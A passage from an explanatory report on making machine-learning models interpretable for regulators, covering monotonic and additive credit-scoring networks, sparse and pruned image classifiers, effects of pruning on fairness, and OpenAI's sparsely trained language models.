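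The sentence leaves out how much each input matters and how the inputs interact. A lattice with 0.5 at every corner satisfies it but gives every applicant the same score, whatever their grades and test scores. In the law school lattice, raising the test score from the lowest to the highest value adds 0.2 for someone with the worst grades and 0.5 for someone with the best. If the top corner were 0.6 instead of 0.9, it would add 0.2 for everyone. Both versions are monotonic but would lead to different admissions decisions, and only the corner values show which one the school is using. Developers can add rules about interactions, including pairwise monotonicity, but they have to choose and justify each one.

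Monotonicity can narrow a gap in outcomes between groups, but it does not guarantee equal outcomes. Wang and Gupta tested a model for ranking school funding requests, constrained so that poverty could never count against a school. In the version with 28 inputs, the constraint reduced the largest gap in favour of less poor schools from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points.

Finally, a model can be monotonic in inputs that it should not use. The TensorFlow tutorial's credit model uses how late a customer is with payments and whether they are married. The constraint ensures that paying late never helps, but it does not limit the use of marital status, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to hold against an applicant. In their census test, You and colleagues used a constraint to build in the gender wage gap. That may be a sensible assumption in a model that predicts earnings,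 but in a lending model the same kind of constraint could guarantee that being a woman never helps an applicant.

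## Credit networks with few interactions

A monotonic network can still be hard to explain if many of its inputs interact. Some researchers have therefore built credit networks in which most inputs cannot interact, and then added monotonicity. Anyone can plot such a network in full, and the plots have shown that ordinary monotonicity does not prevent a model from penalizing a short delinquency more than a long one.

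### One curve for each input

A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) proposed the design in *Neural Additive Models* and trained all the small networks together. If the task is to predict default, a logistic function turns the sum of their outputs into a probability. Each small network has only one input, so it can be drawn as a curve, and the full set of curves describes the model exactly.

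Agarwal and colleagues shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training data. A reader can then see whether a person's card utilisation adds more or less than average to the score. They also train several copies of the model, draw all their curves on one graph and shade the background to show how much data there is. If the curves spread apart at four missed payments and the shading shows little data there, a validator can see that the model has little basis for its answer.

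This network works like the scorecard in the commentary to Regulation B, except that it scores each input with a curve instead of points. A lender can therefore apply the commentary's methods for choosing reasons directly to the network.

How much accuracy an additive network loses depends on how much the inputs interact. On a dataset from FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, linear regression predicted credit scores with a typical error of 4.34. An ordinary network reduced this to 3.32 and the additive network to 3.49, about 84% of the ordinary network's improvement. On Californian house prices, the additive network achieved only about 70% of the improvement, probably in part because of how it handles location. Its curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but an additive model has to make the same adjustment for every house at the same longitude.

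### Dropping inputs and restoring a few pairs

An additive model with 500 inputs has 500 curves, which is too many to read. One way to remove some is to multiply each curve by a weight and penalize the absolute size of the weights, as in Equifax's patent. Training then pushes the weights of the least useful curves to exactly zero, which removes their inputs from the model.

*Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021), by two researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, describes an "explainable neural network". Each of its curves takes a weighted mixture of inputs, such as 0.6 × debt + 0.4 × recent loan applications. Sparsity constraints keep the mixtures short and limit the number of curves. But even a short mixture can be hard to put into words, so Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) dropped mixtures from their next design, *GAMI-Net*. It has one curve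 for each input it keeps, plus a few small networks that each take two inputs.

To choose its inputs, GAMI-Net first trains a curve for each one and ranks the curves by how much they vary across the training data, since a nearly flat curve hardly affects anyone's score. It then adds the curves to an empty model one at a time, from most to least variable, and measures the prediction error on held-out data after each addition. By default, it keeps the smallest set whose error is within 1% of the lowest and prunes the rest. If 14 inputs give the lowest error, 0.200, and nine give 0.2015, it keeps nine.

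The software next selects pairs of inputs. Sixteen inputs can form 120 pairs, so it limits the candidates to pairs with at least one input kept from the first stage. It ranks these by how well they predict the errors left by the single-input curves, trains at most 20 of them, and prunes them in the same way. Finally, it retrains everything that remains. A reviewer can view each pair as a heat map.

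A model that includes pairs of features can represent the same effect in more than one way, which could matter in a refusal notice. Suppose a late payment adds 10 points of risk for everyone. The model could store this as a curve for late payments, or as a heat map for late payments and housing that shows 10 for late payers in every type of housing. The predictions would be identical, but the heat map would suggest that housing contributed to the refusal. Yang and colleagues add a training penalty on the overlap between a pair and the curves for its individual features, which pushes the model towards the first version.

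On artificial data with 100 inputs, of which only six mattered, GAMI-Net kept exactly those six inputs and the two pairs that actually interacted when it had 10,000 examples. A rival additive method based on decision trees kept all 100 inputs and 20 pairs, and only about 80% of the variation in its output came from the real effects. GAMI-Net removed a smaller share of the inputs on real data. It kept 11 of 16 inputs and eight pairs when it predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit. For hourly bicycle rentals, it kept nine of 12 inputs and all 20 pairs, so a reader would have 29 graphs to study.

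GAMI-Net is not monotonic. Yang and colleagues left that to future work. Sudjianto and Zhang later gave it two stars out of four for monotonicity, meaning that developers can enforce monotonicity only roughly.

Sudjianto and Zhang also simplified an ordinary ReLU network, with no limit on interactions, after training. The network, trained on a sample of 16,000 mortgage loans, had only ten hidden units but used 62 linear formulas, one for each pattern of active units. They merged the groups of borrowers covered by these formulas into three and fitted a separate logistic regression to each, which raised the AUC on test data from 0.832 to 0.839. A validator can read three formulas, but the method doesn't guarantee that a borrower's estimated risk won't jump upward if improved finances move them from one group to another.

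### FICO's cap on hidden features

FICO has proposed capping the number of hidden features that drive each score. Zoldi and Nalborski, who both work there, outline the framework in a conference abstract, *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*. Nalborski (2025) explains the steps in slides with the same title and credits two other FICO colleagues, Kennel and Thompson.

Each hidden unit may have only two inputs, or at most three. An earlier FICO method, described in *Deep Dive*, also limited the inputs to each unit. The new framework sorts each input's contribution to a unit into three levels: low, typical and high. Two inputs give 3² = 9 combinations, and someone at the lender can write a reason for each, such as "High # of collections >= $500 and low credit age". Three inputs would need 27 reasons and six would need 729, which Nalborski considers unmanageable.

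The training software applies the cap at the output, where it ranks each applicant's hidden features by the absolute size of their contributions and concentrates learning on the top few. In Nalborski's example, six features contribute 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1, so with a cap of three, the reasons come from those contributing −3.2, 2.3 and 1.2. The network keeps all six features, and another applicant's reasons may come from a different three, so this is sparsity of active units. Three features with two inputs each can still involve six facts about the applicant.

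In the example, the three strongest contributions have different signs, so at least one of them worked in the applicant's favour and cannot be a reason for a refusal. They add up to 0.3, while all six add up to −0.3, so the three features not given as reasons determine the sign of the total. These numbers are only illustrative, and the training is meant to make the remaining features less important, but a supervisor would want to know how small their contributions become for real applicants.

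Zoldi and Nalborski say that the regulatory problem determines the cap, which they put at three or four reasons for credit. But the US provisions described earlier concern only how many reasons are listed, not how many factors may affect the score. A cap that worked would make a list of four reasons more complete than the law requires.

It is not yet possible to judge how much the cap reduces accuracy. The abstract and slides contain no accuracy figures, and FICO does not appear to have published test results elsewhere. Nalborski lists two patent applications.

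### When paying later costs less

Suppose a credit model subtracts 10 points for a payment that is up to six months late and 5 points for one that is more than six months late. The model is monotonic in both inputs, since another late payment of either kind lowers the score. But it can still reward worse behaviour, because a borrower who is five months behind and able to pay would score 5 points higher by waiting two more months than by paying now.

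*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) describes a fault of this kind in an unconstrained additive network trained on data from real borrowers. The public dataset covered about 121,000 people and came from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The network gave more weight to delinquencies of 30–59 days than to those of 60–89 days.

Pairwise monotonicity forbids this. Let s be the number of serious delinquencies and m the number of milder ones. If f is the risk and everything else stays the same, adding c serious delinquencies must raise it at least as much as adding c milder ones:

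f(s + c, m) ≥ f(s, m + c)

The weak version of the rule applies only when the person starts with equal numbers of both (s = m), while the strong version applies from any starting point. Chen and Ye (2023) distinguish the two in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* and suggest the weak version for comparisons of time. One recent loan application should count at least as much as one old one, but it is unclear whether someone with five recent applications is riskier than someone with two recent and three old ones. The strong version suits differences in severity, because an extra 90-day delinquency should count at least as much as an extra 30-day one, whatever else is on the record. The model with penalties of 10 and 5 points breaks both versions.

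### Which inputs must share a network

The weak rule is easy to impose on an additive model. At every value, the curve for the serious input has to be at least as steep as the curve for the milder one. Chen and Ye add a penalty for violations at evenly spaced points along the curves, and increase it until none remain. The strong rule is harder, as the curves from one of their weakly constrained networks show:

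| Number of delinquencies | Risk from 30–59 days | Risk from 60–89 days | Risk from 90 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Someone with one delinquency of each length has a calculated risk of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If they leave the shortest one unpaid for another month, they have two delinquencies of 60–89 days and one of 90 days or more, and their calculated risk falls to 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. It falls because the first delinquency of each length adds the most, so replacing a first mild delinquency with a second, more serious one can lower the total.

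Separate curves cannot solve this sensibly, because the strong rule requires the smallest step on the serious curve to be at least as large as the largest step on the milder one. A second delinquency of 60–89 days adds only 0.3, so a first one of 30–59 days could add at most 0.3. Chen and Ye prove that if the serious curve becomes flat anywhere, the milder input can have no effect. Such curves often flatten, because a tenth missed payment adds little to what a lender knew after the ninth.

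The proposed solution is the monotonic grove of neural additive models, in which inputs that need the strong rule share one small network and each of the others keeps its own curve. When the three delinquency counts share a network, the person with one of each has a risk of 3.1, and waiting another month raises it to 3.2.

Some inputs that need only the weak rule must also join the group. Suppose a model counts delinquencies of 60 days or more in the past year, those of 30–59 days in the past year, and older ones of 30–59 days. The two recent counts need the strong rule, so they share a network, where the effect of a recent 30–59 day delinquency can depend on how many 60-day ones the person has. If the older count had its own curve, its effect could not vary in this way, which would make the comparison between old and recent delinquencies uneven. Chen and Ye put all three counts together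 for this reason. Inputs with only two values, such as whether a patient has diabetes, can stay separate because they can rise only once, which makes the weak and strong rules identical.

A developer has to choose the grouping in advance, because a model with the wrong grouping may still fit the data. Chen and Ye construct a case in which nobody has exactly one mild and one serious delinquency. An additive model fits every record perfectly, but gives that missing combination a default risk of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for two serious delinquencies.

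The grouped network is still easy to inspect. Chen and Ye cap each delinquency count at four, which leaves only 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, so a validator could check the rule on all of them. With continuous inputs, the penalty covers only a grid of points, and Chen and Ye acknowledge that they cannot yet certify the network's behavior between them.

The constraint also allows ties, which are common in the fitted network. For people with no delinquency of 90 days or more, the network's published values are the same whether a delinquency lasted 30–59 or 60–89 days. Chen and Ye write that a lender should take the longer one much more seriously, but the constraint guarantees only that it never counts for less. Although these borrowers no longer gain by waiting, the network gives them no benefit for paying before day 60.

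### Accuracy and violations

Chen and Ye compared these models with an ordinary, fully connected network. The table combines results from both papers and gives the AUC in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Additive, no constraint | Additive, weak rule | Grove, strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.2 | not reported |
| Kaggle borrowers | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
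| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| Heart failure | 87.0 | 89.8 | same as grove | 90.6 |

The constraints barely reduced performance here. On the heart failure data, the grove misclassified 17.6% of test patients and the ordinary network 20.3%. That is a difference of only two people, because the test set had about 74 of the dataset's 299 patients.

The ordinary network used for comparison was small, with one hidden layer of two units. Chen and Ye tried up to 20 units and two layers and saw no obvious improvement, so these datasets may contain few interactions to learn. They do contain nonlinear effects. On the Taiwanese data, logistic regression scored only 73.6 and identified 368 of the 1,623 defaulters in the test set. The unconstrained additive network identified 580, but it raised 262 false alarms, compared with 140 for logistic regression.

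Some violations in the unconstrained additive networks were large. On COMPAS, three juvenile felony charges added 0.37 to the risk score, while one felony and one misdemeanour added 0.65. In the grove, these added 0.56 and 0.53. Chen and Ye worry that an offender might choose a felony to get a better score. That is far-fetched, but a borrower could easily delay a payment for the same reason. They show individual violations but do not count how many people in the data were affected, and they show none of the ordinary network's violations because its behaviour is harder to plot.

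### If the assumed direction is wrong

All these constraints rest on someone's belief about what an input means, and the data sometimes do not fit that belief. Among the Taiwanese customers, the default rate rises until people are three months behind, then falls at four months. Chen and Ye suggest that debt collectors put pressure on the worst payers, or that lenders had already excluded most people with such records. Both explanations are plausible, but Chen and Ye cannot test them because the dataset has no information about collectors or excluded customers.

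Chen and Ye's constraint stopped the curve from falling but did not require it to rise. Without the constraint, the data would have produced a falling curve, so training produced one that is almost flat beyond two months. A customer who is eight months behind therefore gets nearly the same predicted risk as one who is two months behind, which Chen and Ye call "undoubtedly incorrect in practice". They suggest that a lender could ignore the problem if it already refuses customers who are two months behind, or add further constraints if it does not.

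The pneumonia example mentioned earlier, in which more aggressive treatment made asthma appear to lower the risk of death, shows why this matters. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler model made of readable rules revealed the asthma pattern, which the neural networks had presumably learned too.

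The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from a neural network, but they could not tell what else the network had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pairwise interactions on 14,199 of these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model's graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed.

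A monotonicity constraint on asthma would have hidden part of this problem. Since the data favour a negative effect, training would probably have set the effect to zero, just as it flattened the Taiwanese curve. The model would no longer have counted asthma as a benefit, but it would have given no weight to a dangerous condition. It could also have shifted some of the false benefit to related inputs in the dataset, such as wheezing.

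Caruana's reply, in the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), is to keep suspicious inputs in the model, let it "become as biased as it can be", and then inspect the graphs and delete or edit them. An expert can redraw the asthma graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk, which a constraint alone cannot do when the data show the opposite trend. But the expert has to supply the size of the effect, because the data do not show what happens to asthmatic patients who stay at home. If a curve only needs to stop falling, a standard procedure can flatten the falling parts after training, much as Google's software corrects its calibrators.

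Caruana adds that the original pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually receive, and asthmatic patients do die less often. The same may be true of the Taiwanese curve. If collectors do recover money from people who are four months behind, a lender forecasting losses on its existing accounts should keep the fall in the curve, but a lender deciding whom to accept should not treat four months of arrears as a good sign.

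Chen and Ye put less weight on inspection. They argue that a scoring model should be monotonic in delinquencies whatever the data show, and that regulators would hardly accept one that was not, although no US or EU rule described earlier requires this. Their position is reasonable for late payments, since few people would defend a score that rewards them, but it is weaker for inputs whose direction is uncertain. In the heart failure data, their unconstrained additive network associated high blood pressure and diabetes with better survival, and the constraint removed both effects. Chen and Ye do not investigate whether these effects arose by chance, which is possible with only 299 patients, or because patients with these conditions received closer care.

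An additive design lets a bank combine the two approaches. The bank can train the model without constraints, plot the curves, and ask people who know the business to explain every unexpected fall. It can then constrain the model to follow the directions they are willing to defend, and keep both sets of curves in the validation file. A validator who compares the unconstrained curve for four months of arrears with the flat, constrained one will know that the constraint replaced a pattern in the data, and can ask the bank why.

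## Image classifiers with a sparse last layer or pruned weights

The credit networks in the previous section are readable because their inputs have meanings, which individual pixels in a photograph lack. Making a pixel brighter is not evidence for or against the photo showing a dog, so developers can't require the model's score for "dog" to always rise or always fall as that pixel gets brighter. A model that used only a handful of pixels would also have too little information to recognize what the photo shows.

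Researchers have reduced the number of connections inside image classifiers. Removing connections from only the last layer makes the model's decisions somewhat easier to follow. Others have pruned the whole network, but the most careful recent test found that this does not simplify the decisions.

### A short list of features for each class

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers called deep features, and the last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these features. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 deep features, so its last layer has about two million weights for ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes.

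Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the deep features alone and replaced the last layer with one in which most weights are exactly zero. They fitted it with the elastic net, an older statistical method that minimizes

prediction error + λ × [α × (sum of absolute weights) + ½(1 − α) × (sum of squared weights)]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts. The absolute part produces the zeros, as in Equifax's patent. For example, a simple regression might have two uncorrelated features whose weights would be 0.9 and 0.3 without a penalty. If α is 1 and λ is 0.4, the penalty moves each weight 0.4 towards zero but never past it, so the weights become 0.5 and 0 and the second feature drops out. If α is 0, the same λ divides both weights by 1.4, which gives about 0.64 and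 0.21, and no value of λ would make either exactly zero. Including some of the squared part is still useful because it makes closely related features enter the model together.

The software starts with a λ so high that every weight is zero, then lowers it in 100 steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This produces a series of models from sparsest to densest, and a developer can pick any of them. Wong and colleagues picked the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. Computing the whole series for ImageNet took about six hours.

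On ImageNet, a model whose sparse last layer used 20 to 30 deep features per class was nearly as accurate as one with the full last layer, classifying 72.24% of test images correctly compared with 74.03%. Accuracy fell more on a set of ten kinds of scene, such as bridges and hotel rooms, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

The researchers also tested whether a short list of features describes the model well. They first kept only the features with the largest weights, ten for images and five for text, and then only the remaining features. The text model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or not. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

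| Task and last layer | All features | Strongest features only | Other features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, full | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Film reviews, full | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| Film reviews, sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

Wong and colleagues liken such short lists to the principal reasons that lenders give. With only its five strongest features, the full film review model did little better than chance, so a list of them, though accurate, would have left out almost everything behind the model's decisions. In the sparse version, five features were enough to match the whole model's accuracy. The test ranks features by their weights in the model as a whole, whereas a lender ranks reasons for one applicant, so a list drawn up for each case might describe the full model better.

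### What people could predict from the features

To test whether sparsity helps people, the researchers gave tasks to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task showed five features that the model used to recognize one class, without naming the class. Workers saw each feature's weight and a computer-generated image that strongly activates the feature. They chose which of three photos best matched the features. The right answer was the photo with the highest predicted probability of belonging to the class, even if it showed something else. Five workers did each of the 2,000 tasks, which covered 100 classes. Half the tasks used the sparse layer and half used the full one.

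The workers chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the full one. Guessing would have given 33.3%. When the right answer came from a different class, so that the model was in a sense wrong, they still chose correctly in 57.3% of tasks with the sparse layer.

This is good evidence that five features can represent a sparse last layer but not a full one. It is weaker evidence that people understood the model, because the experiment made the features unusually easy to interpret. It used a network trained to withstand deliberately altered images, since the pictures generated for ordinary networks are often hard to make out. With a full last layer, that network had 61.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about 13 percentage points lower than the ordinary one. Its sparse version had 57.7% accuracy and used 39 features per class, so the five features each worker saw were only about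 an eighth of those used for a class.

A sparse last layer also helped people find faults. The researchers could correct more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors by setting a single feature to zero. They showed workers some of these misclassified photos with two features, the top one for the wrong class and the top one for the right class. In 60% of cases, the workers thought the wrong class's feature matched the photo better, which suggests the network had responded to something that was actually there. In other tests, the researchers could make the model identify a "ballplayer" by adding a chain-link fence to a picture, or a "snorkel" by adding water.

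The most useful case for a validator involved a text model for detecting abusive comments, which developers had trained not to treat words for religions and nationalities as signs of abuse. Its sparse version showed that the model had overcorrected and now counted these words as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to abusive comments that the sparse version had caught made it label 74.4% of them harmless. The original model, with its full last layer, labeled 62.2% of the same comments harmless, but the fault was much harder to see in that model. A firm could therefore build a sparse copy to look for problems and keep using the original, as long as it confirms each suspected problem in the original.

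### The features remain opaque

A sparse last layer reduces the number of features used in a decision but doesn't explain what they represent. Each feature is still the output of a deep, densely connected network, and the generated images and word clouds used to interpret it are post-hoc explanations. If an insurer used such a model to assess car damage from photographs, it could truthfully say that the decision rested on 25 features, but it would still have to work out what each one detects.

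Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tried to make the features themselves more general in *QPM*. Their model has only 50 features in total, assigns exactly five to each class, and gives all five the same weight. An optimization program chooses the features and assigns them to classes, and further training then adapts the features to these assignments. On ImageNet the model was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The method of Wong and colleagues, limited to five features per class, reached only 58.0% because it cannot change the features.

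The assignments are easy to read. For example, the model gives Rottweilers and Dobermans four features in common and tells them apart by a fifth, which responds to the head. When a photo didn't show a Doberman's head, the model labelled the dog a Rottweiler, as expected from the explanation.

A model with 1,000 classes and 50 features has to use each feature for 100 classes on average. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, point out that no person could name one concept that matters equally to 100 classes. They trained the same kind of model on a mixture of bird species and car models, which should share almost nothing except colour, and found that it used some features for both birds and cars. An active feature could then mean a type of wing or a type of bumper.

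Their remedy is to split such features after training. For the images that activate a feature, the software records which units in earlier layers are active and checks whether these patterns form separate clusters. If they do, it treats each cluster as a concept and links each class only to the concepts its images show. This separated the birds from the cars perfectly. It also made the model's uncertainty more precise on ImageNet, where lists of possible classes that included the right one 88% of the time became a third shorter. The concepts still have no names, however, and some may not match anything people have a word for.

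### Pruning throughout the network

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) found that pruning weights from every layer of an image classifier did not make its features easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 in steps, retrained it after each one, and counted the units whose activity overlapped with something people had labelled in the images, such as a colour or an object. The count stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then fell along with accuracy. A later survey, *Toward Transparent AI* by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), concludes that sparse weights make it simpler to analyze how units are connected but may not make single units easier to interpret.

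That left open whether the decisions get simpler even if the units do not. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, mainly with a method that drops the weights contributing least to a unit's total. Further training then recovered some of the lost accuracy.

#### Counting the parts behind one decision

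Zhang measured simplicity with class circuits. The main network has 74,160 nodes, including hidden units, attention heads and the outputs of various layers. A class circuit is a small set of these nodes for one class, such as "American alligator". When every other node is fixed at its average value, the circuit must still reproduce the network's yes-or-no decisions about that class, including its mistakes. A training procedure searches for the set, with a penalty for each node it keeps.

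Two circuits are only comparable if they are equally faithful, because a circuit can always be made smaller by letting it reproduce the network less well. Zhang scored faithfulness with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters for heavily pruned networks, which may rarely recognize a given class. If a network labels only 5% of the images "alligator", a circuit that never uses that label agrees with it 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero. For each class, Zhang found the network whose circuit had the lowest kappa and trimmed the other circuits down to that level. For alligators, the lowest kappa was 0.68. The original network's circuit had a kappa of 0.72, and trimming reduced it from 16.7% of all nodes to 15.8%.

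Training after pruning could also change a network's circuits, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same training. The table shows the main results for networks retrained on labelled images. The modularity gap measures how much more cleanly the weights divide into separate groups than they would if shuffled at random.

| Measure | Original | Retrained, not pruned | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
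|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above the original, in a separate comparison | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | not compared | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Removing 90% of the weights nearly quadrupled the modularity gap, so a diagram of the network's connections would look much tidier, but the circuits grew slightly. An average circuit had about 11,100 nodes in the original network, or 15.0% of the total, and between 11,500 and 11,750 in the four pruned networks, two at each level of pruning. That is an increase of 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, with increases of 0.72 and 0.84 points in the two networks pruned by 90%. Circuits of either size are too large for anyone to read as an explanation.

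Retraining accounts for only part of this growth. In the separate comparison, the control network, which was retrained but not pruned, needed 0.24 points more nodes than the original, and the network with 70% of its weights removed needed another 0.58 points.

The evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Pruned networks are fragile. When a random tenth of the nodes are fixed at their averages, the original network keeps 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned networks keep about half, and the 90% pruned networks keep almost none. This fragility could inflate the measured size of their circuits. When Zhang substituted values from other images instead of averages, one of the 90% pruned networks no longer had clearly larger circuits. But none of the checks found that pruning clearly reduced circuit size.

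A developer could still make pruning look successful by counting connections instead of nodes. Circuits in the networks pruned by 90% contain about nine times fewer weights than circuits in the original network, but only because pruning removed weights everywhere. They use at least as large a share of their network's weights as the original circuits do. A supervisor who is told that a model's decisions depend on "nine times fewer connections" should ask how many nodes are involved.

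These results come from two vision transformers pruned after ordinary training. OpenAI's language models, which were trained with sparse weights, do have much smaller circuits. Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity constraint can shape how the computation is organized, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that is already organized.

### Sharper attribution maps after light pruning

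The results of two 2025 studies look more favourable to pruning, at least in small amounts. Both studies used attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned ResNet-18, a small network that sorted photos into ten classes. With one of their two mapping methods, the maps became more concentrated on a few pixels and were most faithful with about 20% of the weights removed. The other method's maps became more faithful only after heavier pruning. They also extracted the visual patterns the network used to recognize parachutes. With up to 20% of the weights removed, these were mostly canopies and sky. From 30% onwards, they were increasingly mixed with unrelated textures and water, though accuracy hardly changed.

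Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of each map fell inside the object's outline. Removing 15% of the weights from ResNet-18 and 25.8% from ResNet-50 improved both accuracy and the map scores. One of their two vision transformers had no pruning level that improved both, and they conclude that pruning generally makes models harder to interpret.

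These findings don't contradict Zhang's. The gains come mostly from light pruning, while Zhang's circuits come from networks that had lost at least 70% of their weights. Also, a map shows only where in the image the evidence was, and a network could process the same small patch of pixels with a simple computation or a very complicated one.

These measures have weaknesses. A map can stay inside the object's outline and still be unfaithful to the network. If a network recognizes snorkels by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, but doing so would lower its score on the measure used by Cassano and colleagues. Suwal and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how fast accuracy fell. But a fragile network loses accuracy quickly whichever pixels are removed, so Zhang compared each map with a random ordering of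 the pixels. The maps' advantage over random order fell from 0.18 in the original network to 0.14 with 70% of the weights removed and 0.01 with 90%. Suwal and colleagues describe no such comparison, so fragility could explain some of their apparent gain, although its effect may be slight with 20% of the weights removed.

Neither 2025 study describes a control network that received the same extra training without pruning. Cassano and colleagues repeated the full training schedule after every round of pruning, so their pruned networks had trained for longer than the original. The extra training could explain why accuracy also rose at the sweet spots. In 10 of 14 comparisons in Zhang's experiments, retraining alone changed the scores for units, learned features and maps at least as much as pruning to 70% did. Before crediting pruning for better explanations, a firm should check whether more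 training alone would have produced them.

### Uneven damage

Pruning can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%, the largest drop among the 100 classes examined. Restoring only the removed weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability given to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. So the circuits identify the weights each class depends on, even though they are too large to read.

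Retraining repairs much of the harm from moderate pruning. With 70% of the weights pruned, the remaining differences between classes were about as large as those caused by retraining an unpruned network. With 90% pruned, classes lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on average, and most of the differences between them were due to pruning rather than variation from retraining. Classes with larger circuits in the original network tended to lose more.

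Researchers have found similar effects for people. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Hooker and colleagues showed that compressing vision models consistently worsens the unequal treatment of underrepresented groups. The same paper cites Iofinova and colleagues, who linked bias in extremely sparse vision models to greater uncertainty in their outputs. However, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech models, describes the effect of compression on bias as an open question, with results that vary by method, field and group. It mentions one earlier experiment in which a form of pruning reduced bias.

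Supervisors have reason to care because the usual summary figures can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of people in a group of 900 and 90% in a group of 100. After pruning, it is still correct for 90% of the larger group but only 80% of the smaller one. Overall accuracy falls by one point, to 89%, while the smaller group's error rate doubles. Such unequal effects may still be unlawful under some US lending laws. Firms often prune models to save money on computing, and if they do so after validation, the earlier tests for unequal treatment no longer apply to the model in use.

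The supervisor could ask for error rates by group for the model before pruning, the model after pruning, and an unpruned copy given the same extra training. Comparing them requires no understanding of the network's internals, but each group needs enough cases. Zhang had 50 test photos per class, so one photo changed a class's accuracy by two percentage points. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models per setting to distinguish damage caused by pruning from chance variation, and few lenders would train that many.

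## OpenAI's language models with most connections removed

Pruning a vision transformer after training left its circuits about as large as before. Gao and colleagues instead imposed sparsity during training, and some of the circuits in their small language models are simple enough to draw on one page. These circuits show how the models close quotation marks and brackets in computer code, a task very different from making a decision about a person. A later replication found that the method for extracting circuits can return circuits that the model does not use.

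### Training with few weights

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Gao and colleagues trained transformers, the standard design, on Python code written by other OpenAI models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. Its attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its other layers, made of ordinary hidden units, process each token separately. Every layer reads from the lists and adds its results to them.

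In each training step, the algorithm first adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, as usual. It then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contained the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and the limit was two weights, the algorithm would keep 0.9 and −0.6. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough. The limit usually falls over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

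With so few connections, each hidden unit receives only a few of the numbers that represent a token. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

### Finding the circuit for a task

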